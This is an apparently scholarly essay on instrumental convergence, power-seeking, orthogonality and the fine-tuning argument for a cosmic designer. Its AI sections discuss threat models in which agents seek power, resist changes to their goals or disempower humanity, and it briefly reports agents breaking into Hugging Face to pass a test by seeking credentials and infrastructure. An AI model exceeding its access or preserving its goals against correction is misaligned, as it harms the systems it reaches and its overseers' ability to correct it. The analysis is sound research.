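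The number of reassignments gives a probability only if the reassignments are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Arguments that count the goals compatible with an AI's training have the same weakness.

The original theorems also cover only perfect decision-makers. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend them to any procedure that is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples, which involves no intelligence, takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so it picks B for five of the six settings. A procedure that picks A whatever the setting has no such tendency. Summarizing the work in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking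 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli warn that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over people. But the result is still a count of settings, and developers don't choose settings at random, so the count doesn't give the probability that a trained agent will seek power.

### Is power worth the cost?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something if having it would be useful. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much of his time and he would probably fail.

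Costs make a considerable difference to the toy case. Suppose the value of every outcome is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and going through the right door costs 0.2. The probability that the right door is best becomes

(1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.2^(k+1)) / (k + 1)

With two outcomes on the right, the penalty for going right lowers the chance that the agent goes that way from 67 to 47 per cent, so it will now go left more often. With nine, the chance falls from 90 to 70 per cent. It can never exceed 80 per cent, because no outcome on the right can make up for the penalty if the one on the left is worth more than 0.8.

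One might reply that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is assuming something about the superintelligence's goals. That is true of how much the agent minds what it takes to get them, but a very capable agent could also get the same resources using less time and material, whatever it wants.

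Gallow then asks what a superintelligence he calls Sia would do if her desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds three biases in her choices when she has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row.

First, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that might lead to many different outcomes has an expected utility close to the average, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. An act whose outcome is certain is more likely to be either very good or very bad, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If the value of each outcome has a standard deviation of σ, the expected utility of an act with only one possible outcome also has a standard deviation of σ. For an even gamble between four outcomes, it is only σ/2. Gallow sees no reason to think that this bias favours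 acquiring resources or technology. If anything, it would count against Sia making herself smarter, because she would be less able to foresee what she will do afterwards.

Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* now, or first change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires can't make her worse off, and is better if she prefers *b*. If she also cares whether her desires have changed, there are three possible outcomes, two of which require keeping her desires. By the toy formula, she will keep them two times out of three. Gallow also describes a case where she would change them. Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing the left button makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button makes her want only to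 push the left one. Changing her desires is then the best way to satisfy the ones she has now.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that has given up a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This may be correct about what makes an agent irrational. But while an agent that chooses by expected utility still has a goal, it will compare the futures in which it keeps that goal with those in which it doesn't.

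Gallow's third bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia is offered a different prize every day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably turn down the first. But he argues that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan is to take the safe option immediately, while the others are to play once and then stop, play twice and then stop, and so on. Gallow concludes that a random Sia who commits herself to a plan will probably pull the trigger.

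Sia behaves this strangely because Gallow assumes she can care about anything, including how many rounds she has played. An agent that cares only about what happens after the game would see no difference between being alive after two rounds and being alive without having played, so it would have no reason to play unless it preferred being dead. Gallow defends his assumption by pointing out that a machine calculating π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to use humanity's atoms for something else. So the case for convergence is stronger for agents that care only about results than for agents that also care about what they do along the way.

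Gallow points out that even where there is a bias, an act can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

### More power in some ways and less in others

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis than Gallow and assumes less about the agent's goals. He requires only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some more, an agent with random goals will choose it more often than not. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent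 is practically certain to choose it.

Real positions are rarely so easy to compare, because most choices close off some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3 in 12, leaving the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing nine of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position because it can eliminate the outcome it values at 0. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, prefers the second because its chance of getting the outcome it values is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 9.

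| Agent | Expected utility if it can eliminate an outcome | Expected utility if it can favour an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants help reaching its one good outcome. An observer who doesn't know which outcomes an agent prefers must still estimate whether it is likely to be easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's assumptions don't specify which is more likely.

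The problem largely disappears for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because almost any goal would give an agent reason to want that power. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about an agent with a realistic chance of near-absolute power than about one among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and could mean losing a quiet life. Even an agent with that chance might not seek power if it expected to do very well without it. But Tarsney points out that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

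An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. They all have complete power over the pizza at once. They couldn't all have it if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the usual warnings about AI need a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. They need AI systems to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. It isn't enough that power would help the systems achieve their goals, or even that they would pursue some of it. Thorstad says he wants money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI could likewise have several goals, some of which limit how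 it pursues the others.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce an AI with no such restraints. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but not that it would act on that understanding, and it had nothing to gain by lying or by telling the truth. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to pass a test, and they looked for credentials and infrastructure, which are textbook instrumental goals. This falls far short of disempowering humanity, so it is much stronger evidence for Bostrom's claim that agents pursue such goals than for the claim Thorstad attacks.

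Another objection, made in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin 2024), is that Bostrom needs an account of what it is for something to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts undermine his frightening conclusions. But Gallow and Tarsney avoid the word "promote" by calculating which act has the highest expected utility, and they still find some convergence, though less than Bostrom claimed.

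### Purposes in an alien machine

Someone who finds an unknown machine has to reason from the instruments to the goals. *Instrumental Convergence* (Yudkowsky, 2025) describes a structure on a distant planet, made of giant metal pipes and superconducting cables that carry high-voltage currents. Yudkowsky used a similar machine in "Recognizing Intelligence", a post of 7 November 2008, to ask how anyone could recognise intelligence without knowing its purpose. If intelligence is the ability to hit a small target, it seems impossible to recognise a hit without knowing the target.

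His answer was that the explorers can identify smaller targets. Most metal shapes would jam or fly apart if you turned them against each other, but the gears in this machine mesh, so whoever made them apparently wanted to transmit force from one place to another. Metal is useful for this because it keeps its shape, which lets a part go on doing the same job. The explorers can work this out without knowing whether the machine makes cheesecakes or paperclips.

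The explorers do have to assume that the makers' goals are fairly orderly. A maker who wanted something unrelated at every moment would have no use for durable parts. If the explorers considered every possible goal equally probable, including the goal of having each grain of dust exactly where it is, they would have no reason to pick out the machine rather than the dust beside it. They recognise it as a machine only because they consider goals that stay the same across time and place more probable.

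Convergence makes it easier to recognise an instrumental goal but harder to identify the final goal behind it. Suppose a cheesecake maker and a paperclip maker would each use superconducting cables 90 per cent of the time. Finding the cables then doesn't help the explorers choose between the two makers, because the likelihood ratio is 1. They would learn more from a part that only one of the makers could use, such as an oven.

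The machine's maker might also have had no plan. In a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence*, one reader suggested that alien "bees" might assemble such machines by instinct, as bees build hives and beavers build dams. In that case, the reader would expect the machines to be much alike. Natural selection has even produced gears, which the young of one jumping insect have on their hind legs. So meshing gears are evidence that something selected them for a function, but not necessarily that anyone thought about it.

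### Can a mind of any intelligence want anything?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count grains of sand. If all sufficiently intelligent agents instead ended up with the same final goals, instrumental goals would be less important.

The thesis fits a view of the mind that goes back to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume. On this view, beliefs are meant to fit the world but desires are not, so no amount of knowledge can show that a final desire is mistaken. If you want gin and learn that the glass in front of you contains petrol, you will lose your instrumental desire to drink from the glass, but you will still want gin.

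Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully reasonable being, an agent could be extremely good at planning without being reasonable in that sense. But with this definition, the thesis doesn't rule out that agents that are reasonable as well as skilled would converge on the same goals.

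The thesis is also about what is possible, so it doesn't assign a probability to any goal. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we should treat an undesigned superintelligence's desires as a random sample. But he thinks it fair to doubt this, because an AI trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else. At most, orthogonality implies that an observer can't infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence alone.

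### Would greater understanding change what a mind wants?

Immanuel Kant is the best-known opponent of Hume's view. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* attributes to Kant's followers the view that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. A commenter objects that Kant's moral law is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. The essay's argument is easier to assess without deciding what Kant meant.

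One argument for common goals starts from the instrumental convergence thesis. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because it helps with any goal, and a superintelligence wouldn't be satisfied with our shallow understanding of the universe. In trying to understand the universe fully, it might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of values. Perhaps this knowledge would make any rational agent abandon its earlier desires. Agents that began with very different goals would then end up with the same one.

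The argument depends on the last step, from knowing about a cosmic purpose to adopting it. A Humean would say that a sand counter could learn the purpose of the universe and go on counting sand. This step is also in tension with the claim that every agent wants knowledge, because Good's theorem guarantees that free information is worth having only if it doesn't change what the agent wants. If the sand counter suspected that a complete theory of the universe would make it lose interest in sand, it would have a reason not to learn that theory. It might still learn the truth unexpectedly, so this doesn't rule out convergence, but we can't assume that every agent would seek the truth.

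The Oxford University Press essay limits its claim to rational agents with conscious goals, and grants that a machine could be extremely effective without either trait. But it argues that a superintelligence would need to be a rational agent to be reliably friendly, because it would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer. If so, the reliably friendly machines that people most want to build are also the most likely to converge on the same goals.

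We could predict that very capable agents will share values without knowing what those values will be, and they might not be good for humans. For example, a superintelligence designed to be friendly might discover a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and set us aside for a higher purpose.

Mazeika and colleagues found similar preferences in larger language models. This is not good evidence that very capable agents converge by discovering moral truths, because the models' overlapping training text could make them agree even if there were no such truths.

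### Swinburne's argument that God must be good

In *The Existence of God*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that God's perfect goodness follows from his omniscience and perfect freedom, and so doesn't need to be assumed separately.

Swinburne starts from the claim that anyone who acts on purpose sees something good in what they do. Recognising that an action is good already gives a person some inclination to do it. People often do something worse because they also have desires that reason doesn't control. A smoker may light a cigarette even though they know it would be best not to. A perfectly free being has no such desires, so it always does what it believes to be best. An omniscient being makes no mistakes about what is best, if there are truths about it. A perfectly free and omniscient being will therefore always do the best action, if there is one.

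Swinburne's argument depends on the claim that recognising something as good is enough to motivate an agent that has no other desires. Hume's followers would conclude instead that this being will know everything about what is good and do nothing, because only desires can move an agent and it has none of the kind that move people. Swinburne also needs there to be moral truths for God to know, since otherwise omniscience wouldn't include any knowledge of what to do.

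Even if the argument works, it applies to very few agents. A trained AI or a limited designer could know far more than any human and still have desires that don't come from reason. Making it more capable would help it satisfy those desires without removing them. The argument also leaves open much of what God would do. Swinburne accepts that several actions may be equally good, and that sometimes every possible action has a better alternative. In those cases he can predict only that God will do something good. To predict anything more definite, he needs claims about what is good, such as that living beings have value.

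### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers whether very powerful agents might share norms even if their final goals differ. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever beings have preferences or agreements that prevail on the largest scale, which might be advanced civilisations, other superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or gods. He argues that if these beings have norms, humans may have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect those norms, and it would be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail everywhere.

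He hedges nearly every part of this. He claims only that such norms "may well" exist and that we may have reason to follow them, and he recommends humility rather than offering a code of cosmic law.

The proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since agents can keep an agreement for instrumental reasons. Merchants with different religions can use the same weights and measures because they all want to trade. But the content of an agreement depends on what its members want and how much they need one another, and we don't know either of these about the host. If one member were powerful enough to ignore the others, it would have little instrumental reason to keep any agreement, and its final goals would matter much more than the shared norms.

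## Can anything be known about what a designer of universes would want?

Swinburne could predict only that God will do something good. An argument from the universe to a designer needs a more definite prediction, although a surprisingly weak one is enough.

The fine-tuning argument starts from numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory explains them. One is the effective cosmological constant, which governs how fast the expansion of the universe accelerates. If it had been much larger, the universe would have expanded too quickly for complex structures to form, and if it had been far enough below zero, the universe would have collapsed before they could form. *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument* (Boyce, 2026) cites estimates, based on quantum field theory alone, that put the chance of a value close enough to zero for life at between 1 in 10⁶⁰ and 1 in 10¹²⁰.

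Let L be the claim that the universe permits life, D the claim that a designer fixed its features, and N the claim that only physical factors did. By Bayes' rule, learning L multiplies the odds of D against N by

P(L | D) / P(L | N)

The astrophysicist Luke Barnes gives the argument in this form in *A Reasonable Little Question* and estimates that P(L | N) is about 1 in 10¹³⁶. The other premise is that P(L | D) is not also extremely low, though it doesn't need to be high. Even if the chance that a designer would make a universe that permits life were only one in a trillion, P(L | D) would still be 10¹²⁴ times P(L | N). Critics dispute the figure for P(L | N) too, but we can assume for now that it is right.

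Such a tiny chance of life without a designer doesn't settle whether there is one. The philosopher Miles Donahue explains why in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, using an example from Michael Rota. Suppose a poker dealer gives himself three royal flushes in a row, in hearts, diamonds and spades. An honest deal would produce those exact hands about once in 18 billion billion tries. It would produce your own three worthless hands just as rarely, but you don't suspect anybody of arranging those. You suspect the dealer because a cheat has a reason to choose royal flushes. Even if only one cheat in a million were that brazen, the dealer's hands would be about 18 trillion times more probable from a cheat than from an honest dealer. You can work this out only because you know which hands win at poker and why people cheat.

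### From footprints to universes

David Hume made an early version of the objection in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If you find a human footprint on a beach, you can infer that there was probably another one, which has since disappeared, because you already know that people have two feet. Without that knowledge, you could infer only that something of that shape had pressed on the sand. Hume argued that we have no such knowledge of God, whom we know only through a single product and can't compare with other beings of the same kind.

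The philosopher Elliott Sober restated the point in terms of likelihoods in "The Design Argument" (2003). William Paley, a clergyman writing two centuries earlier, had argued that an eye needs a maker just as a watch does, since both have parts that work together for a purpose. Sober accepts the inference to a watchmaker because we have independent evidence that people want to tell the time and know how to cut gears, so we would expect them to make things like watches. A designer of animals would be likely to make the eyes they have only if it wanted them to see and was inclined to give them eyes of that kind. We have no independent evidence of that. We can't get it from the eyes themselves either, because whatever animals were like, we could say that their designer must have wanted them that way.

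This is a problem for some critics of design as well. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the panda's "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone, is too clumsy to be the work of a sensible God. Sober replies that Gould doesn't know what kind of thumb God would want a panda to have.

An alien machine falls somewhere between the watch and the eye. Explorers who know nothing of its maker's final goal can still guess some instrumental ones, since anyone who wants to transmit force has a use for gears. But an omnipotent designer doesn't need gears or anything else as a means, because it can bring about what it wants directly. (John Stuart Mill thought that signs of contrivance in nature were evidence against an omnipotent designer for this reason.)

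One could try to avoid the problem by putting the aim into the hypothesis. Jason Waller points out that a detective tests the claim that Smith murdered Charles, not the claim that Smith did something at the scene. He therefore proposes testing the claim that there is a designer who wanted intelligent life. If this designer is omnipotent, the likelihood of a life-permitting universe is 1. But the prior is now

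P(designer who wants life) = P(designer) × P(wants life | designer)

If there is one chance in a trillion that a designer would want life, Waller's change multiplies the likelihood by a trillion and divides the prior by a trillion, so the final odds are the same. If nobody can assign a value to that chance, as Donahue points out, nobody can assign one to the new prior either. The detective is better off because he knows something about how often people commit murder and why.

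### Unknown preferences and unknown options

Graham Oppy doubts that we can conclude very much about what kind of universe to expect if we assume only that it has an intelligent designer. Jan Narveson adds that a "super-creator" could have made any kind of universe. Narveson's remark isn't enough by itself, because a hypothesis can be compatible with every outcome and still make some more probable than others. A card cheat could deal himself any hand, but he is more likely to deal himself a good one. What we can conclude about the universe therefore depends on whether we have any idea which universes a designer would prefer.

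Manson (2018) argues in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* that God's mind is so different from ours that we can't judge what God would be likely to create, or even whether God would create anything. Donahue illustrates the worry with a designer whose favourite universe contains a single iron atom, or fourteen argon atoms spread across billions of light years.

Manson also argues from the range of things God could make. Suppose we have no reason to think God prefers one kind of universe to another. The probability that God would make one like ours is then the number of ways of making such a universe divided by the total number of options. An omnipotent being could create minds without bodies, use miracles to sustain life under laws that would otherwise rule it out, or create things we can't imagine. The total is therefore far larger than the number of ways of making a universe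 like ours, and we don't know how much larger.

This problem would remain even if we knew that God wanted company. *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love* (Sinhababu 2017) points out that a designer could also choose the psychophysical laws, which determine what physical things have minds. If those laws made electric charge sufficient for romantic desire, every hydrogen atom would consist of a proton and an electron in love. A designer who wanted happy, intelligent beings could have them whatever the values of the physical constants, and so would not need to fine-tune anything.

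Donahue concedes that he can't say how likely God would be to make minds that depend on bodies. But he compares this to a murder trial in which the defendant's fingerprint is on the barrel of the gun. Nobody knows how probable a print at that exact spot would be if he were guilty, but nobody knows how probable it would be if he were innocent either, so the exact spot doesn't matter. Donahue proposes to treat our psychophysical laws the same way. If M stands for those laws, then

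P(L & M | D) / P(L & M | N) = [P(M | D) / P(M | N)] × [P(L | M & D) / P(L | M & N)]

He takes the first ratio on the right to be 1, because the absence of a designer gives us no reason to expect these laws. Given these laws, a God who wants minds has to make a universe that permits something like brains.

Sinhababu thinks that a God who wanted minds would be much more likely to choose laws that let almost anything have one, which would make the first ratio less than 1. Donahue answers that we can't tell whether such a world would be better than ours, and that a world where electrons fall in love sounds chaotic. He may be right, but he is appealing to our ignorance of what God would value to defend an argument that depends on our knowing something about it.

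### A creed in the stars

Suppose the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a 4th-century statement of Christian belief, in English. Surely this would be evidence for God. A sceptic could reply that we can't infer anything from it, because we have no idea how probable it is that God would want to write a creed in the stars. John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs think this reply would look foolish, and that it is no better as an objection to the fine-tuning argument. Roger White argues more generally that if we know nothing about what a being capable of creating life would prefer, nothing it could do would give us evidence that it exists.

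Barnes turns this into a test for objections to the fine-tuning argument. He imagines finding the opening of the Gospel of John inside every atom, and calls the resulting inference an "Awesome Theistic Argument". He argues that any objection that would also defeat this argument must be wrong, unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases.

Manson replies that someone can be sceptical about one claim about God's psychology without being sceptical about all of them. Similarly, you may have no idea what your neighbour would name a boat and still be fairly sure he would answer the door if you knocked.

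Donahue argues that whether a sceptic can say this depends on why they are sceptical. If God's mind is too different from ours for us to judge what God would create, we presumably can't judge what God would write either. Manson's argument about options has the same problem, because an omnipotent being could announce its existence in countless ways, or not at all. Donahue concludes that neither argument succeeds. But he doesn't think the example of the stars saves the fine-tuning argument, because being able to judge what God would do in one case doesn't show that God would be at all likely to make a universe with life.

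Boyce identifies a relevant difference between the cases. When we read the creed in the stars, we already know about human history, including that some documents claim to reveal God's intentions. We therefore have some idea what a God who wanted to address us might say. The usual fine-tuning argument treats the existence of a life-permitting universe as the evidence, so we have to judge its likelihood without assuming that there are any people, let alone scriptures. This gives the sceptic a better reply than Manson's, because it explains why we would know more in the first case than in the second. The same kind of difference mattered to Sober, who accepted the inference to a watchmaker because of what we already know about people.

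### Unknown or unknowable?

Although Manson's arguments fail, a more modest objection remains. Someone might say that we *don't* know how probable life would be if there were a designer, without saying that we *can't* know. You don't know what proportion of the cars on a particular road are going to the airport, but you could stop them and ask. One good argument might give us a rough value for a probability that is merely unknown, but no argument could do so if it is unknowable. Donahue thinks that Sober, Oppy, Narveson and Manson may have needed only the modest claim, since the fine-tuning argument is incomplete until somebody gives a reason for its premise.

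Defenders of the fine-tuning argument have sometimes tried to do without an account of what a designer would want. Hawthorne and Isaacs call it "ludicrous" to think that God's making a fine-tuned universe could be as improbable as 1 in 10¹²⁰. Barnes says that the likelihood isn't vanishingly small unless someone produces a positive argument that it is. Others stipulate a figure of one in a billion and call this generous to the sceptic. Manson disagrees, and he has a point, because a low figure is a concession only if there is some reason to think that the true one is higher. Donahue gives the example of a lottery, where your chance of winning is tiny but wouldn't necessarily be higher if God existed. Hawthorne and Isaacs may be right that ordinary uncertainty about a designer rules out a figure as extreme as 1 in 10¹²⁰, but that depends on how one should spread probability over goals one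 knows nothing about.

The most promising positive reason to think a designer would want life is that life is valuable. Rota and Philip Goff both use this value to explain why singling out life isn't arbitrary. Goff points out that the strong nuclear force, with its value of 0.007, could be called fine-tuned for life, but a value of 0.009 might be fine-tuned for a universe with exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons. Both reply that life has objective value and a particular number of neutrons doesn't. Rota adds a general principle that if we can see a powerful reason for an agent to do something, and no comparable reason for it not to, we should give some non-negligible probability to its doing it.

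This principle is reasonable for people, whose motives we know something about, but less obvious for a designer about whom we know only that it can make universes. If the orthogonality thesis is right, such a designer could understand that people are valuable and still want three iron atoms. Donahue considers a designer with such a strange taste and admits that it is hard to say exactly where the objection goes wrong. He thinks it must go wrong somewhere, and gives another imaginary discovery as his reason. If astronomers found the first thousand digits of π in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, he says they would infer an intelligence because π is objectively significant. They wouldn't worry that the intelligence might not care about mathematics.

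Astronomers who found the digits of π in radiation would probably infer an intelligence. But they could explain the digits by a wish to communicate, since anyone able to measure the radiation would recognise the number. They wouldn't need to assume that designers generally care about whatever is objectively significant. Life is less obviously a message, so this explanation may not fit it as well.

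The argument from value is stronger if the designer is a perfectly good God, who would care about value by definition. But this hypothesis is more specific, so it has a lower prior than the bare claim that there is a designer, unless something like Swinburne's derivation of God's goodness works. Manson also doubts that a perfect God would have any reason to create. If God's value is infinite, adding people of finite value leaves the total unchanged. Donahue replies that God might create people for their own good rather than to increase the total. That seems right, since parents don't usually have children to raise the amount of value in the world.

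The philosopher Paul Draper suggests that our universe may contain so much suffering, most of it in animals that lived before people existed, that a good God would have preferred not to make it. Donahue answers that we have seen only a small part of the universe and can't calculate its total value, so for all we know the good outweighs the bad. He uses our ignorance here to defend the fine-tuning argument, but many religious philosophers use it much more widely.

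### Sceptical theism

In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that dies slowly and in agony under a burning tree, far from any human being. Nobody can think of a good that required this, so it looks like evidence against a God who is both good and omnipotent. Sceptical theists reply that we can't judge what reasons God has for permitting evil. Stephen Wykstra compares us to a one-month-old baby trying to understand its parents' motives. Michael Bergmann argues that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, or the connections we know of between them, are representative of all the possible ones. On his view, concluding that the fawn's death had no justification because we can't find one is like concluding that no dogs are tall because we have only met chihuahuas.

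Donahue (2024), in *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly*, applies the same reasoning to creation. We think God might well make conscious beings because we know of no greater good that God could have only by not making them. But if the goods we know of aren't representative, there may be one we have never thought of. Someone who won't conclude that God would prevent the Holocaust because it was bad can't be confident that God would create people because they are good. Draper, Richard Gale and Manson had made similar complaints.

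Perry Hendricks tries to avoid this problem by arguing that things are good to the extent that they resemble God. God is conscious, so the best worlds contain conscious beings, and we can see this without comparing all the possible goods. But by the same reasoning, God would probably have prevented the Holocaust, which killed millions of beings who resembled God. Boyce adds that, for all we know, imperfect copies of God might be grotesque, or God's uniqueness might be valuable in itself.

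Donahue thinks that Kirk Durston's kind of sceptical theism does better. Durston bases his scepticism on the complexity of history rather than on unknown goods. If Winston Churchill's mother had fallen asleep in a slightly different position on the night he was conceived, Churchill would not have existed and the Second World War might have gone very differently. We can't know that the world would have been better without a particular evil, because we would have to know everything that would have followed from its absence, including what free people would have chosen. But we don't need to trace all of history to think that God could make at least one world with free people that was better than no world at all, and we have no proof that ours isn't such a world.

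This is a real difference, because the critic has to make a detailed claim about our history and the defender of fine-tuning doesn't. But Nevin Climenhaga objects to every form of sceptical theism. He argues that we ought to judge a hypothesis by all our evidence, which includes the world's evils as well as its fine-tuning. If we can't say how probable those evils are if God exists, we can't say how probable they and fine-tuning are together, so we can't tell which side the whole of the evidence favours. Donahue suggests leaving out any evidence whose likelihood is truly inscrutable, and says that if this is wrong, his attempt to reconcile the two positions fails. The suggestion is risky, because it would let people protect a hypothesis by persuading others that the strongest evidence against it is impossible to assess.

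Boyce tries to infer God's aims from history instead of moral reasoning. He starts from what people knew before they discovered fine-tuning, which is that life exists and that several religions claim to have learned from God that he intended it. Even an atheist might think that if there is a God, there is a fair chance that one of those religions is right about this. The new evidence is then the discovery of how strict the physical requirements for life are.

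As a simplified example, suppose that strict and lax requirements for life were initially equally probable, and that without God, life would arise half the time if they were lax and one time in 10⁶⁰ if they were strict. Given that life exists, the probability of strict requirements would then be only about 2 in 10⁶⁰ if there were no God. But an omnipotent God who intended to make life could do it just as easily either way, so the probability would remain one half if such a God existed. If God exists and, given what the religions claim, there is a one in ten chance that he intended life, strict requirements have a probability of at least one in 20. Discovering them would therefore be strong evidence for God.

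Jonathan Weisberg and Hans Halvorson object that a God who wanted life would have no reason to make life's requirements so strict. Boyce answers that strict requirements take an omnipotent being no extra effort, and that the most elegant laws might happen to have them. A sceptical theist has more trouble explaining why anyone should trust the religious claims, since God might have reasons to deceive us that we can't imagine. Boyce borrows Aaron Segal's reply that we might have evidence that God's testimony is reliable, or might reasonably accept testimony unless we have reason to doubt it. The appeal to evidence seems weak here, because nobody can check a statement about why God made the universe.

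So a sceptical theist can consistently say that God might well have made life, if they base this on what people report God has told them. But Boyce's argument shows only how the discovery that life has strict requirements should change the odds, not what the odds were before the discovery, when people already knew about life and the evils of history. It also applies only to a designer that someone claims to have heard from.

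## Must a designer's possible goals be weighed even if none is known?

Suppose nobody has heard from the designer and nothing else reveals what it wants. We can still list things it might want. The likelihood of a universe that permits life is then an average over the list, just as the likelihood of a suitcase was an average over people's reasons for driving to the airport:

P(L | D) = Σ P(g | D) × P(L | g, D)

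L is again the claim that the universe permits life, and D is the claim that a designer fixed the universe's features. The sum has one term for each possible goal *g*. If the designer is omnipotent, the second factor is 1 when the goal is life and 0 when the goal is to avoid life. For other goals, such as black holes or vast empty spaces, the second factor depends on the physics. The first factor, the weight of each goal, is the hard one to determine.

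Hawthorne and Isaacs (2018), in *Fine-tuning Fine-tuning*, think we can be very unsure how to weigh a designer's possible goals and still rule out a probability as low as 1 in 10¹²⁰ that it wants life. That is roughly their figure for life arising by chance, and about the chance that a fair coin lands heads 399 times in a row. To accept so low a probability, you would have to be as sure that the designer doesn't want life as you are that the coin won't do this, and it is hard to be that sure of what anyone wants, especially a stranger.

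But ordinary uncertainty does produce numbers like this when there are enough possibilities. If you shuffle two packs of cards thoroughly, the chance that both end up in orders you wrote down beforehand is about 1.5 in 10¹³⁶. You need no special knowledge of the cards to be that confident that they won't. So we need to know whether wanting life is one of a vast number of possibilities, like one order of the cards, or one of a fairly short list of things a designer might want.

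### One reason in n

Barnes tries to settle this by counting reasons. He supposes that a designer has *n* possible main reasons for making a universe. One is to make physical life, and the last is a catch-all for any unlisted reason or no reason at all. To make the case hardest for his own argument, he assumes that none of the other reasons would lead to life even as a side effect. P(L | D), the probability of life given a designer, then equals the probability that the designer's main reason is to make life. Barnes says that if we have no idea which reason the designer acts on, we can't justify putting that probability much below 1/*n*. On his figure for life by chance, a designer would lose its advantage over chance only if there were about 10¹³⁶ reasons as plausible as making life, and he doubts that there are.

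(All this assumes that the designer makes some universe or other. Barnes thinks the assumption is harmless, because if there is no designer, there is no reason for a universe to exist either.)

The designer does so much better than chance because Barnes spreads the probability over the values of the constants when there is no designer, but over reasons for choosing them when there is one. He uses reasons because an agent chooses constants for what they lead to. That is a fair description of agents, but *n* depends on how finely we divide the reasons, just as the two watchers' answers depended on how they divided the airport traffic.

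Donahue thinks we could go on splitting forever. A designer might want black holes, or three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the range that permits life. Goff's example of a universe with exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons generalises the point, because every setting of the constants is tuned for something, and a designer could choose the setting to get that thing. If we therefore count one goal for each setting and weight them all equally, the goals that lead to life have a total weight equal to the share of settings that permit life, which is the same as the probability of getting life by chance. Manley, in *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory*, warns that on some very natural ways of assigning probabilities, fine-tuning doesn't support belief in God at all. Spreading probability evenly over the settings would be one of them.

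Barnes replied to Donahue privately that an infinite list of reasons isn't enough, because the other reasons must also be as plausible as life. Infinitely many separate goals can't all have the same probability, since any equal share above zero would add up to more than 1. Some goals must therefore be more probable than others, but life isn't necessarily one of the more probable ones.

### Is one in a billion generous?

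The defenders who simply assume a probability of one in a billion don't have to count reasons, and on Barnes's figure the designer is still ahead of chance by a factor of 10¹²⁷. But as Manson objected, that assumption is generous only if the true figure is likely to be higher. The sceptic's complaint was that we have no basis for any value, however low. Even one in 10⁵⁰ would leave the designer far ahead of chance, so a sceptic who accepts any such number has conceded the dispute.

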